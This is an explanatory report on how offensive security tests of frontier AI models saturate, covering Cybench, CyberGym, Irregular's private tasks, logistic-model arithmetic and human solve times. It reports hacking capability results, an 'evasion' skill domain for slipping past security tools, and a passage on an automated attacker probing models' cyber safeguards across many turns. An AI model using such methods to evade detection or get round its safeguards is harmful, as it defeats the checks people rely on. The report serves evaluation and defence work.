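# Keeping offensive security evaluations informative as frontier AI models saturate them

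## What an offensive security test measures and when it stops telling models apart

An offensive security evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Testers give the model a target they control, a goal such as reading a protected file, and tools like those a human attacker would use. Then they record whether the model reaches the goal. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and governments run them to anticipate new capabilities. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two years earlier the best models could barely finish beginners' tasks.

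Since late 2025, testers have had the opposite problem, because the strongest models solve nearly everything in many established tests. Two models with near-perfect scores can still differ greatly in ability. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that by the last quarter of 2025 his company considered the public tests "totally saturated" and "useless". Such tests can still tell weaker models apart, so "useless" is an overstatement, but they no longer separate the models that people worry about most.

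### The parts of a test

A score depends on the whole test setup, of which the model is only one part. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 40 security puzzles from human competitions. Each task consists of a written goal, some starter files and an evaluator, which is a program that compares the submitted answer with the right one. The target is the system under attack, for example a small vulnerable server running in a software container.

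A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs an agent scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In the Cybench scaffold, the model reads its memory and writes a command, then the software runs the command and adds the output to memory for the next round. The choice of scaffold affects models differently. When Zhang and colleagues added web search or a fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse.

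Testers limit the loop with a token budget, a cap on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a word or part of one.) AISI has used 2.5 million tokens for short tasks and 100 million for long ones. It concedes that the lower cap, together with a simple scaffold, understates what models can do, but keeps the cap so that models can be compared under equal conditions.

Tests also differ in how many attempts they allow and how they score them. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, allowed three submissions per Cybench puzzle and averaged the results of three separate runs. Other testers report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This can be much higher than pass@1, the single-attempt success rate, because a model that solves a task half the time will almost certainly solve it at least once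 in 12 independent attempts. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers about fifteen cyber tests whose scoring rules include pass@1, pass@8, pass@12 and pass@16, so comparing percentages from different tests is of little use.

### Puzzles, simulated networks and real systems

Most published scores come from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which are security puzzles that a player solves by recovering a hidden string called the flag. Human CTF contests come in two forms. In a puzzle or "Jeopardy"-style contest, teams pick challenges off a board and nobody interferes with them. In an attack-and-defence contest, each team protects its own services while breaking into the others'. Cybench takes its tasks only from puzzle contests.

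Puzzles are easy to grade because a program only has to check for the right string. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own tests, Ghanem (2025) lists what puzzles leave out. The typical puzzle runs on Linux, uses a handful of containers that can all connect to one another, and has few false trails and no one watching for intruders.

A cyber range restores some of what isolated puzzles leave out by having an agent chain many steps to reach a goal in a simulated network of several machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) lists the stages that such puzzles tend to skip: discovering exposed services, gaining a first foothold, collecting internal information and spreading from machine to machine. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and no active defenders, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

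*FrontierCyber*, which the testing company Irregular released in June 2026, goes further by testing models on real systems with their ordinary defences in place, including physical phones, databases and hosted services. Irregular does not plant vulnerabilities in these systems or tell the model where to look. It sets the starting position and the goal, and a flag appears only when the model achieves the goal. The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is, so Irregular has to estimate the difficulty and correct the estimate after the runs.

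Across all these designs, finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system, should be distinguished from building an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it. An attacker needs to do both, but most tests provide the vulnerability, or a description of it, and measure exploit building. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test of finding vulnerabilities in source code. A list of newly found bugs doesn't fill this gap because, as Irregular points out, the faulty code may never run in the system as its owners have set it up, or an attacker's input may have no way of reaching it.

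### What the results are for

Amazon's safety framework requires an offensive cyber evaluation to keep the company from deploying a model that would make attacks significantly easier. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes one that combined automated tests with attacks by human experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies on 50 CTFs from Irregular and concludes that the Beam model's offensive ability is "competent but clearly bounded". A fixed suite, whose tasks stay the same from one model to the next, can support such a conclusion as long as the model fails a fair share of the tasks.

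Governments want thresholds and forecasts from offensive security tests. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

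*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses AISI's scores to estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. Defenders have about that long to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

These uses require different kinds of tasks. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, an agency needs tasks that are informative near the threshold, and it hardly matters if the best models solve them all. To measure a lag, or to choose safeguards in proportion to a model's strength, it needs tasks that are informative at the top. A developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs tasks that the model fails. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) likewise argues that a test adds little to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe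 enough to use, once several models score close to perfect on it.

### Saturation in the logistic model

Educational testing supplies a simple piece of mathematics for this. The one-parameter logistic model, which *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) traces to Rasch in 1960, gives each AI model a single number for ability and each task a single number for difficulty, on the same scale:

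P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

The information that a task carries about a model's ability is P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of passing the task. It peaks at 0.25, when passing and failing are equally likely, and falls towards zero at both ends because, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains, a tester learns very little from a result that was almost certain in advance. The information in a whole test is the sum over its tasks. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives the standard error of the ability estimate as one divided by the square root of that sum.

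Suppose a test has 40 equally hard tasks, each model gets one attempt at each task, and two models differ in ability by 1 unit. If P₁ and P₂ are the models' chances of solving a task, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of P₁(1 − P₁)/40 + P₂(1 − P₂)/40. Whether the test can tell the models apart depends on how their abilities compare with the difficulty of the tasks.

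| Ability minus difficulty, weaker and stronger model | Expected scores | Expected tasks solved | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50% and 73% | 20.0 and 29.2 | 23.1 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 88% and 95% | 35.2 and 38.1 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.2% and 99.3% | 39.3 and 39.7 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| −5 and −4 | 0.7% and 1.8% | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

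In mid-range, the gap just exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Near the top, the same gap amounts to less than half a task, and the tester would need about 730 tasks of this difficulty to detect it, compared with 32 in mid-range. Standard errors are a rough guide so close to 100%, but counting perfect scores supports the same conclusion. The weaker model would solve all 40 tasks in 48% of tests and the stronger in 76%, so both would get perfect scores in more than a third of comparisons. The test becomes less able to separate the models well before that point. The gap between 88% and 95% is only 1.2 standard errors, even though those scores look clearly different on a chart.

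The same arithmetic explains why a saturated test can show that a model has reached a level but not how far above it the model is. A model less than about 2.6 units above the tasks' difficulty would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty, so 40 out of 40 is good evidence that the model is at least that strong. But the score sets no upper limit on the model's ability, because models 5 and 15 units above the tasks' difficulty will both usually solve everything.

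In the spring of 2026, some observers thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found two causes for this impression. Some of the results came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and many of the tests behind the comparison were close to saturated. Newer exploit-building tests that were not close to saturated showed a large gap between the two models.

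Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, which spreads the information over a wider range of abilities. For the strongest models, though, nearly all of the information comes from the few hardest tasks. Only eight of the 70 short tasks behind AISI's estimate of the open-model lag are at expert level, so only those eight can provide much information about a model that has mastered the rest. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found the same pattern in tests of language models generally, where the estimated information of many items fell almost to zero, most severely for the weakest and strongest models.

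The logistic model also simplifies by using one number, "ability", to represent all of an AI model's skill. A model may be strong in cryptography and weak in web security, so this number is a kind of average, and two models with equal scores may have solved different tasks.

A test is saturated when the strongest models score so near the maximum that it cannot separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions, that the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and that they are close to the highest score observed. The definition does not depend on matching human performance, since models can still differ above the human level. Nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks in the study were saturated.

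Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index runs from 0 to 1 and compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error, which is calculated using the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself. This makes the standard error larger, so a small suite can look partly saturated even when the models' scores are far apart. If the first and fifth models scored 73% and 50% on 40 tasks, the index would be 0.47, which Akhtar and colleagues class as moderate. If they scored 99.3% and 98.2%, it would be 0.97.

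The discussion so far concerns only scores, but a run also produces a transcript. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* kept only the transcripts of tasks that models had solved, had an AI judge compare them in pairs, and used the comparisons to predict ability on harder tasks. The squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model matched the average of the earlier ones. For cyber tasks, removing the record of tool use raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79. The method can fail when a new kind of model appears. Judges from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models of early 2025, but this result comes from science and mathematics because the cyber data do not go back that far.

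### Ceilings below 100% and scores of zero

The highest score a model can reach on a test, its effective ceiling, is often below 100% because some tasks may have wrong problem statements or demand something impossible. Epoch AI estimates the ceiling at 95% for one public cyber test and 65% for another. With a ceiling of 65%, a model that scores 60% has earned 92% of the achievable score. But the second test's developers think that 60% to 70% of its tasks are possible, so a model at 60% might have a seventh of the achievable score left to gain, or none.

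A test also fails to tell models apart when they all score zero, as in the last row of the table. The tester learns that the tasks are too hard, but not which model is closest to solving them. Akhtar and colleagues call this clustering of models at a similar low level "stagnation", and they note that such a test may become useful again when models improve. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models had mostly saturated the company's single-skill tasks, including the hard ones, while no model it had tested could solve anything in its new suite of longer attack scenarios.

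The useful stretch between the two can be short. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest range, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Success rate alone therefore distinguishes both Astra models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but not from each other.

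## Scores on fixed task suites, 2024 to 2026

### Cybench

Cybench has an unusually full dated record of how a fixed suite saturates. Zhang and colleagues released it in August 2024 with 40 puzzles from the HackTheBox Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert competitions. The puzzles cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and a miscellaneous category. Each puzzle comes with subtasks that guide a model through intermediate steps, but the scores below are for models working without them.

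Zhang and colleagues wanted Cybench to include tasks hard enough to measure future improvement, so that it would remain relevant "for years to come". The fastest human team took almost 25 hours to solve the hardest task. Without guidance, none of the eight models in the first round solved a task that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

Cybench remained informative for about 18 months. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from late 2025, reports that scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The 10% must be the score of a model from early 2024, because Cybench didn't exist yet. Most models stayed below 25% through late 2024, and the steep climb came in the second half of 2025. The upward trend is more reliable than its exact slope, because the chart behind these figures mixes results on different subsets of the puzzles and includes some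 older models' scores that were lowered because of contamination.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of a 37-puzzle subset with ten attempts at each puzzle. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% with ten attempts. Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher with a single attempt than Opus 4.1 did with ten, although Opus 4.1 was only two months older.

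The later scores come from system cards, the documents in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. All scores in this table are pass@1.

| Model | Date of card | Puzzles run | Score as first reported | Score after regrading, on 35 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 39 | 82% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 37 | 90% | 96% |
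| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 35 | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows scores from a corrected chart. By the time it released Mythos Preview, Anthropic had discovered that its grader had marked some correct submissions as wrong, and the corrected scores were higher for all three older models. Opus 4.5 received three different scores even though the model hadn't changed: 82% at first, 79% when listed beside Opus 4.6, and 89% in the corrected chart. That ten-point range is more than three times the original gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic also dropped puzzles over this period for infrastructure reasons, so it isn't possible to tell how much of each change came from the grader and how much from the smaller set.

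Secondary accounts disagree about whether Opus 4.6 scored 93% or 100%, but Anthropic reported both numbers. In the model's card, Anthropic reports an average pass@1 of 93%, and 100% when the model gets 30 attempts at each puzzle. Two months later, the regraded pass@1 was also 100%. Some of the missing seven points were therefore due to a faulty grader, which had kept the highest achievable pass@1 below 100%. Opus 4.6 may already have reached that limit.

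Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in the Opus 4.6 system card, and Sonnet 4.6's scores support that. Anthropic did not consider Sonnet 4.6 a frontier model and skipped the external government testing it had arranged for Opus 4.6. Yet the two models were only three points apart at pass@1, or about one puzzle, and both reached 100% with 30 attempts. On the wider set Anthropic uses, which combines Cybench puzzles with challenges built by outside experts, both solved 13 of 13 web challenges, 16 of 18 in cryptography, 5 of 7 in exploitation, 6 of 6 in reverse engineering and 5 of 5 on small networks.

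Mythos Preview then solved each of the 35 puzzles in all ten attempts. The corrected score for Opus 4.6, from 30 attempts per puzzle, rounds to 100%, so at most five of its 1,050 attempts failed. The two models' Cybench scores are therefore practically the same. On CyberGym, a larger suite where scores could still rise, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Anthropic had stopped running Cybench by June 2026.

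### InterCode-CTF, CVE-Bench and the British tiers

InterCode-CTF, from 2023, is an easier predecessor of Cybench. It has 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a contest for school students, and a model passes each one by submitting the right flag. In December 2024, Palisade Research reached 95% with a simple agent, ordinary tools and several attempts per puzzle, up from a previous best of 72%. InterCode-CTF was therefore saturated while most models still scored below 25% on Cybench, which has professional-level tasks.

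CVE-Bench (March 2025) uses known flaws in real software rather than puzzles. It contains 40 critical web application vulnerabilities from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The agent has to attack a working copy of the application, and a program checks whether it has caused one of several specified kinds of damage, such as reading a protected file or taking the service offline. A pass is therefore stronger evidence that the agent can exploit a flaw than a correct answer to a question about it. In the developers' first tests, the best agent exploited up to 13% of the vulnerabilities.

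AISI sorts its short tasks into four difficulty tiers, from beginner to expert. If testers report the tiers separately, the suite can remain useful after models saturate the lower ones. An average over all the tasks would give strong models similarly high scores because they all do well on the easy ones. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reproduces AISI's conclusions about the expert tier, where Mythos 5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview and better than GPT-5.5. The expert tier therefore still separated some leading models four months after Anthropic had declared Cybench saturated. But if the tier contains only the eight tasks that AISI used in its open-model estimate, it is a narrow basis for comparison.

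### CyberGym

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each based on a known vulnerability in an open-source project. The model gets a general description of the weakness and has to produce an input that triggers it, which is called targeted vulnerability reproduction. This takes more searching than a task that names the faulty line but less than one with no description, and it doesn't require a working exploit. Anthropic's system cards report results from one attempt at each task in the suite.

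The early scores depended heavily on spending. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the vulnerabilities under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per vulnerability. With no limit and 30 attempts per task, it reproduced 66.7%, at about $45 per task. Opus 4.6 matched that score in February 2026 with one attempt per task, and two months later Mythos Preview scored 83%.

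After that the scores levelled off. In June Anthropic reported these results:

| Model | Described vulnerability reproduced | Any crash produced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 95.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 97.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 99.4% |

If the runs count as independent samples, the gap between the two Mythos models is about half a standard error, and the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is about four. CyberGym could therefore still place Opus 4.8 below the two Mythos models but couldn't show which of those two was better.

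Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview may have tied on CyberGym because they are equally good, so the tie does not prove that the test is saturated. AISI also found them similar on its own cyber tests. But Mythos 5 was better at building exploits for a set of already patched Firefox flaws, producing a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. CyberGym's tasks end before that step, so its scores would not show this difference even if all the tasks were still hard.

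As the crash column shows, Mythos 5 crashed the target program in nearly every task, but in about one task in six it did not trigger the vulnerability described. Some of those tasks may be hard, and others may have descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. If many of the descriptions are too vague, 84% may be close to the highest achievable score.

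Anthropic soon stopped using CyberGym. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, omits the test from the cyber evaluations. In the later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives saturation as the reason for retiring it.

### Irregular's private tasks

Models may have improved on public suites partly by training on published solutions. Irregular keeps its tasks private and designs them to avoid overlap with public challenges, so its results are a useful check on this.

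Irregular's Atomic Tasks are self-contained tests of single skills, sorted into easy, medium and hard. The hard ones require a model to combine several vulnerabilities, work out undocumented network protocols or break unfamiliar cryptography. Irregular found that success rates on the hard tasks were near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. Cybench scores rose most steeply over the same period, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the rise on Cybench.

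Each point on the curve, including the 60%, is an average across the most capable models available at that date, and Irregular also changed the scaffolds over time. It attributes the jump to better reasoning, better training data, and improved scaffolding and tools. The curve therefore shows what the best available systems could do at each date, but not how much a given model had improved over its predecessor.

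A direct comparison of two models came in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes average success rates on the company's 22 Atomic Challenges, which cover three domains:

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra has reached the maximum score in network attack and vulnerability research. In evasion, which means getting past security tools without being noticed or blocked, its score barely differed from the earlier model's, although Astra was much stronger overall. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of longer attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for the earlier model to 59% for Astra.

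Astra's 52% average on evasion may make that domain look more informative than it is. In the logistic model, a task is most informative when the chance of success is about one half, but a 52% average can also come from a mixture of tasks that a model nearly always solves and tasks that it never solves. Irregular's other figures suggest some such mixture. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once and had perfect scores in the other two domains, so the two it never solved must be evasion challenges. If there were seven evasion challenges, for example, Astra would average 73% on five of them and zero on the other two. Each challenge would then be worth 14 points, and a modest improvement in skill could easily fail to show.

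The result is good evidence that evasion skill had not saturated, but only weak evidence that it didn't change between the two models. "Offensive ability" therefore can't be treated as one quantity that has reached its maximum. A single average over the 22 challenges would have hidden the difference between skills, as would a suite with no defences to evade. Irregular also found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, possibly because of trouble with evasion, though Irregular doesn't say that this was the cause.

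### How long the suites lasted

Three of the public suites have a reasonably clear end date.

| Suite | Released | Stopped separating leading models | Lifespan | Evidence for the end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 2023 | December 2024 | Under two years | An agent scores 95% |
| Cybench | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | Opus 4.6 scores 93%, later corrected to 100% |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | June 2026 | 12 months | The top two models score 83.8% and 83.1% |

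These end dates are judgements. Those for Cybench and CyberGym rest mostly on scores from Anthropic's models, and the suites might have distinguished between another developer's models for a little longer. Three suites are too few to establish that lifespans are shrinking, but they suggest that anyone who releases a fixed suite today should plan for about a year of use with frontier models.

The useful period can be even shorter, because a suite may be too hard for models in its first months. Models scored near zero on Irregular's hard tier until mid-2025, then reached about 60% within a few months. Most models likewise scored below 25% on Cybench for the rest of 2024, and nearly all of the increase in top scores came in 2025. Harder tasks delay saturation, but for some of the added time scores are too low to be informative.

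Developers have responded by replacing tests quickly. The two headline cyber tests in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, are CyScenarioBench and CVE Rediscovery. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. It scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, compared with 78.3%, which leaves the next model little room to improve on that test. Replacing tests this often also makes it harder to compare models over time. Anthropic stopped running Cybench, so its newer models have no Cybench scores to compare with those from 2024 and 2025, and any comparison has to use another test that was run on both generations.

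### Uses of a saturated suite

A saturated suite can still rank models weaker than the best ones. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Meta's report on its open-weight Code World Model includes such a comparison. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used Cybench and CVE-Bench to compare models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. AISI's estimate of the open-model lag relies on the same principle.

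The old scores are also useful for comparing new models with earlier ones. A new open model that solves 60% of Cybench at the first attempt roughly matches the score Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. When an open model reaches 100%, policymakers learn that the skill needed to solve every Cybench task is now available without safeguards.

Such a reading may overstate a newer model's ability, because the model has had more opportunity to train on published solutions. The reference score may also be wrong. If a tester with an accurate grader finds that a model scores 89%, they should place it level with Opus 4.5. If they compared it with the 82% that Anthropic first published for Opus 4.5, the model would seem to be well ahead.

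Saturated suites can also catch regressions, where a new version is worse than the old one. Sometimes a developer wants a model to be worse at hacking. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, reports that Anthropic tried to lower the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. A suite that the previous model had saturated gives a stable baseline for checking such an attempt, but it reveals only large losses. In the logistic model, an AI model whose ability is 5 units above the tasks' difficulty solves 99% of them. If it loses 2 units, it still solves 95%, a drop of fewer than two tasks out of 40. If it loses 4 units, it solves 73%. A model could therefore lose much of its most advanced skill and keep a nearly perfect score on Cybench. To check whether it has reduced a model's most advanced skills, the developer needs a test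 that the earlier model had not saturated.

The same stability helps testers check their test setup. If a model suddenly fails a task it has always solved, the cause is more likely to be a broken server, a faulty grader or a refusal than a loss of skill. A failure on a difficult new task is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill to solve it.

Anthropic used this property when it tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. It wrote a set of offensive tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that any failure would probably come from the safeguards and not from a lack of ability. An automated attacker tried to get each model to carry out the shorter tasks. It had up to 400 turns per run and could back up whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker completed most of these tasks with Opus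 4.6, which has no blocking cyber safeguards, and with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 under their default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5.

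## Human solve times as a measure of difficulty

When every model solves a task, or none does, testers can't estimate its difficulty from model results, so they usually use data from human competitions. Hundreds or thousands of teams attempt the same puzzles, and the contest platform logs which teams solved each one and when.

### Points, solve counts and first solve times

The crudest measure is the number of points a task is worth. In some contests the organisers set the points before anyone has competed, so the points are a guess about difficulty. Other contests let the results set the value. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, a documentation page for a contest platform, gives a rule that lowers a task's value as more teams solve it:

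value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves / decay)²

Here "decay" is the number of solves at which a task's value reaches its minimum. If a task starts at 500 points with a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50, it is worth 484 points after 10 solves, 400 after 25 and 100 after 50. The new value applies to every team, including those that solved the task early. A task's final points therefore correspond to its exact solve count only below the decay limit. Tasks with 50 and 500 solves would both be worth 100 points.

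Solve counts depend on who entered, so twenty solves at a school contest indicate a different difficulty than twenty at a professional one, and a tester can't convert between them using the counts alone. First solve time, or how long the fastest team took, is at least measured in minutes. One rule in rCTF's *Scoring providers* bases points directly on first solve time, giving a task the maximum if its first solve comes after 80% of the contest has passed.

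Zhang and colleagues chose first solve time as the difficulty measure for Cybench because it is based on teams' actual performance rather than an organiser's guess. The 40 tasks have first solve times from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, a 747-fold range, spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The measure worked well in the first round of tests, where models solved 73% of the tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes and none with longer times.

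The 11-minute line depended on the test setup as well as the models. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent 15 steps. In a joint American and British government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent with 100 steps and a different scaffold solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes. First solve time ranked the tasks sensibly, but it could not show at what solve time models would fail.

### Errors in first solve time

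Some of Cybench's times are estimates. For the 17 tasks from Hack The Box, a security training platform that runs contests, Zhang and colleagues used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every task. Another team may have been faster on a given task, so these times can be too long but not too short. For one of the two HKCert tasks, the organisers announced 4 hours 52 minutes into the contest that four teams had solved it. Zhang and colleagues assumed the task was released with the second batch, four hours in, and recorded 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the time should be more than five times as long.

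A bigger problem is that the fastest team is not a typical expert. It may have seen the same trick before, or guessed right at the first attempt. The fastest time also falls as more teams compete. Suppose that half of all teams would solve a task within an hour and that solve times are lognormal, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.7. The fastest time for the same task would typically be about 5 minutes with 100 teams and 2.5 minutes with 1,000. Cybench includes tasks from contests with more than 4,000 teams and from contests with fewer than 1,000.

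Peters (2025) used Cybench's times as an anchor for estimating human times on other security tasks. Models in that study managed only much shorter tasks than models in comparable work on software engineering. After a reader objected to the use of record times, Peters agreed that they could be a significant part of the reason. Peters had hoped to collect submission times from old contest websites, but most of the pages were missing or inaccessible, so nobody can now work out a typical time for many older tasks.

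Other errors make the times too long. The clock usually starts when the contest opens or the task is released, not when a team begins work. A team that solves three one-hour tasks in a row will have logged times of one, two and three hours. Teams also split up to work on several tasks at once, or put several people on the same task, so one logged hour may represent five hours of labour or ten minutes.

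Hack The Box uses a better measure for its own tasks, the median time from when a participant first downloads the files or starts the target to when they submit the flag. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) used this measure for a contest in March 2025 and found that agents could solve tasks that took a median participant about an hour. The measure excludes the time before a participant starts a task, and the median doesn't depend on one exceptional team. It still leaves out everyone who gave up, which matters most on the hardest tasks, where few people finish.

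Better timing cannot remove the last error, which is that people and models find different things hard. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran agents and human teams on the same new tasks. About 92% of agents solved one logic task, compared with 44% of human teams, but in reverse engineering the agents' solve rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the human teams'. The samples are small, with 12 agent configurations sharing three models and only three reverse-engineering tasks. One of the agents' failures also had little to do with reasoning, because the agent used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display.

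*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) reports that the top team at the Insomni'hack contest solved 27 of 30 tasks using AI. The other three were a task of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and a task that required players to talk the organisers into something in person. These three tasks need not be especially hard for a person.

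Still, tasks that are hard for humans are often hard for models too. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025 and found that it usually struggled on the same tasks as everyone else. In one contest, the only task that defeated every AI team also had the lowest human solve rate, about 14%. Human data can sort tasks into rough bands of difficulty, but it is much less reliable for judging whether a two-hour task is harder for a model than a one-hour task.

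### Contests between people and agents

If people and agents attempt the same tasks over the same days, a tester can compare them without first rating each task's difficulty. Palisade Research and Hack The Box organised the first such public contest, AI vs. Humans, on 14–16 March 2025. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 cryptography and reverse engineering tasks, with $7,500 in prizes for AI teams. The organisers used only tasks that an agent could complete locally, without attacking another machine, and aimed for a difficulty at which Palisade's own simple agent would solve about half.

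The tasks turned out to be too easy. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents in the results solved 19, which put them between 20th and 33rd place. Petrov and Volkov report that the best agent placed in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but it was in the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one task.

With so many ties, speed decided the ranking. Petrov and Volkov plotted the number of tasks each team had solved against time, and the agents' curves rose about as steeply as those of the best human teams. Some of the fast human players said they were quick because they were experienced competitors who knew the standard techniques. A rank based on speed can be fragile. Anthropic's researcher was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late, and it finished 30th. With its curve shifted 32 minutes earlier, it would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams.

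A week later some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a general Hack The Box contest with 62 tasks and 8,129 human teams. The best agent solved 20 tasks and came 859th. Palisade's three agents solved between two and five, largely because their scaffold could not interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the tasks required. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about the models' abilities.

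The best agent in both contests was CAI, made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. Its makers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, explain the low rank in Cyber Apocalypse by the fact that they switched it off after three hours, when it was 22nd. They then entered it in three more contests:

| Contest | Opponents | Time the agent ran | Result | Final rank |
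|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos OT (industrial control systems) | More than 1,200 teams | 24 of 48 hours | 32 of 34 flags | 6th |
| UWSP Pointer Overflow | 635 teams | About 24 hours, spread over 60 | 11,500 of 16,000 points | 21st |
| Neurogrid | 155 AI teams | 43 hours | 41 of 45 flags | 1st |

In the Dragos contest, CAI was the first to reach 10,000 points, after 5.4 hours, and briefly led. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute its final rank to the pause at 24 hours. That explanation is only partly convincing, because CAI had stopped scoring at 20.3 hours, with two tasks left that it could not solve. No team solved one of them, and the other was worth 1,000 points, exactly the margin by which the leading teams finished ahead of CAI.

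They also calculate that CAI would have reached the maximum in Pointer Overflow within about 80 hours if it had kept going. This assumes that the tasks it had not solved were no harder than those it had, which is unlikely. An agent's early speed is a poor guide to how far it will get. In an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb, for example, Claude solved 13 of 30 tasks in the first hour and was in fourth place, but solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

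Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' conclusion that puzzle contests have become "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents" was too strong for 2025. Their only outright win was against other AI teams. In April 2025, Claude solved no tasks at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests, although about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none.

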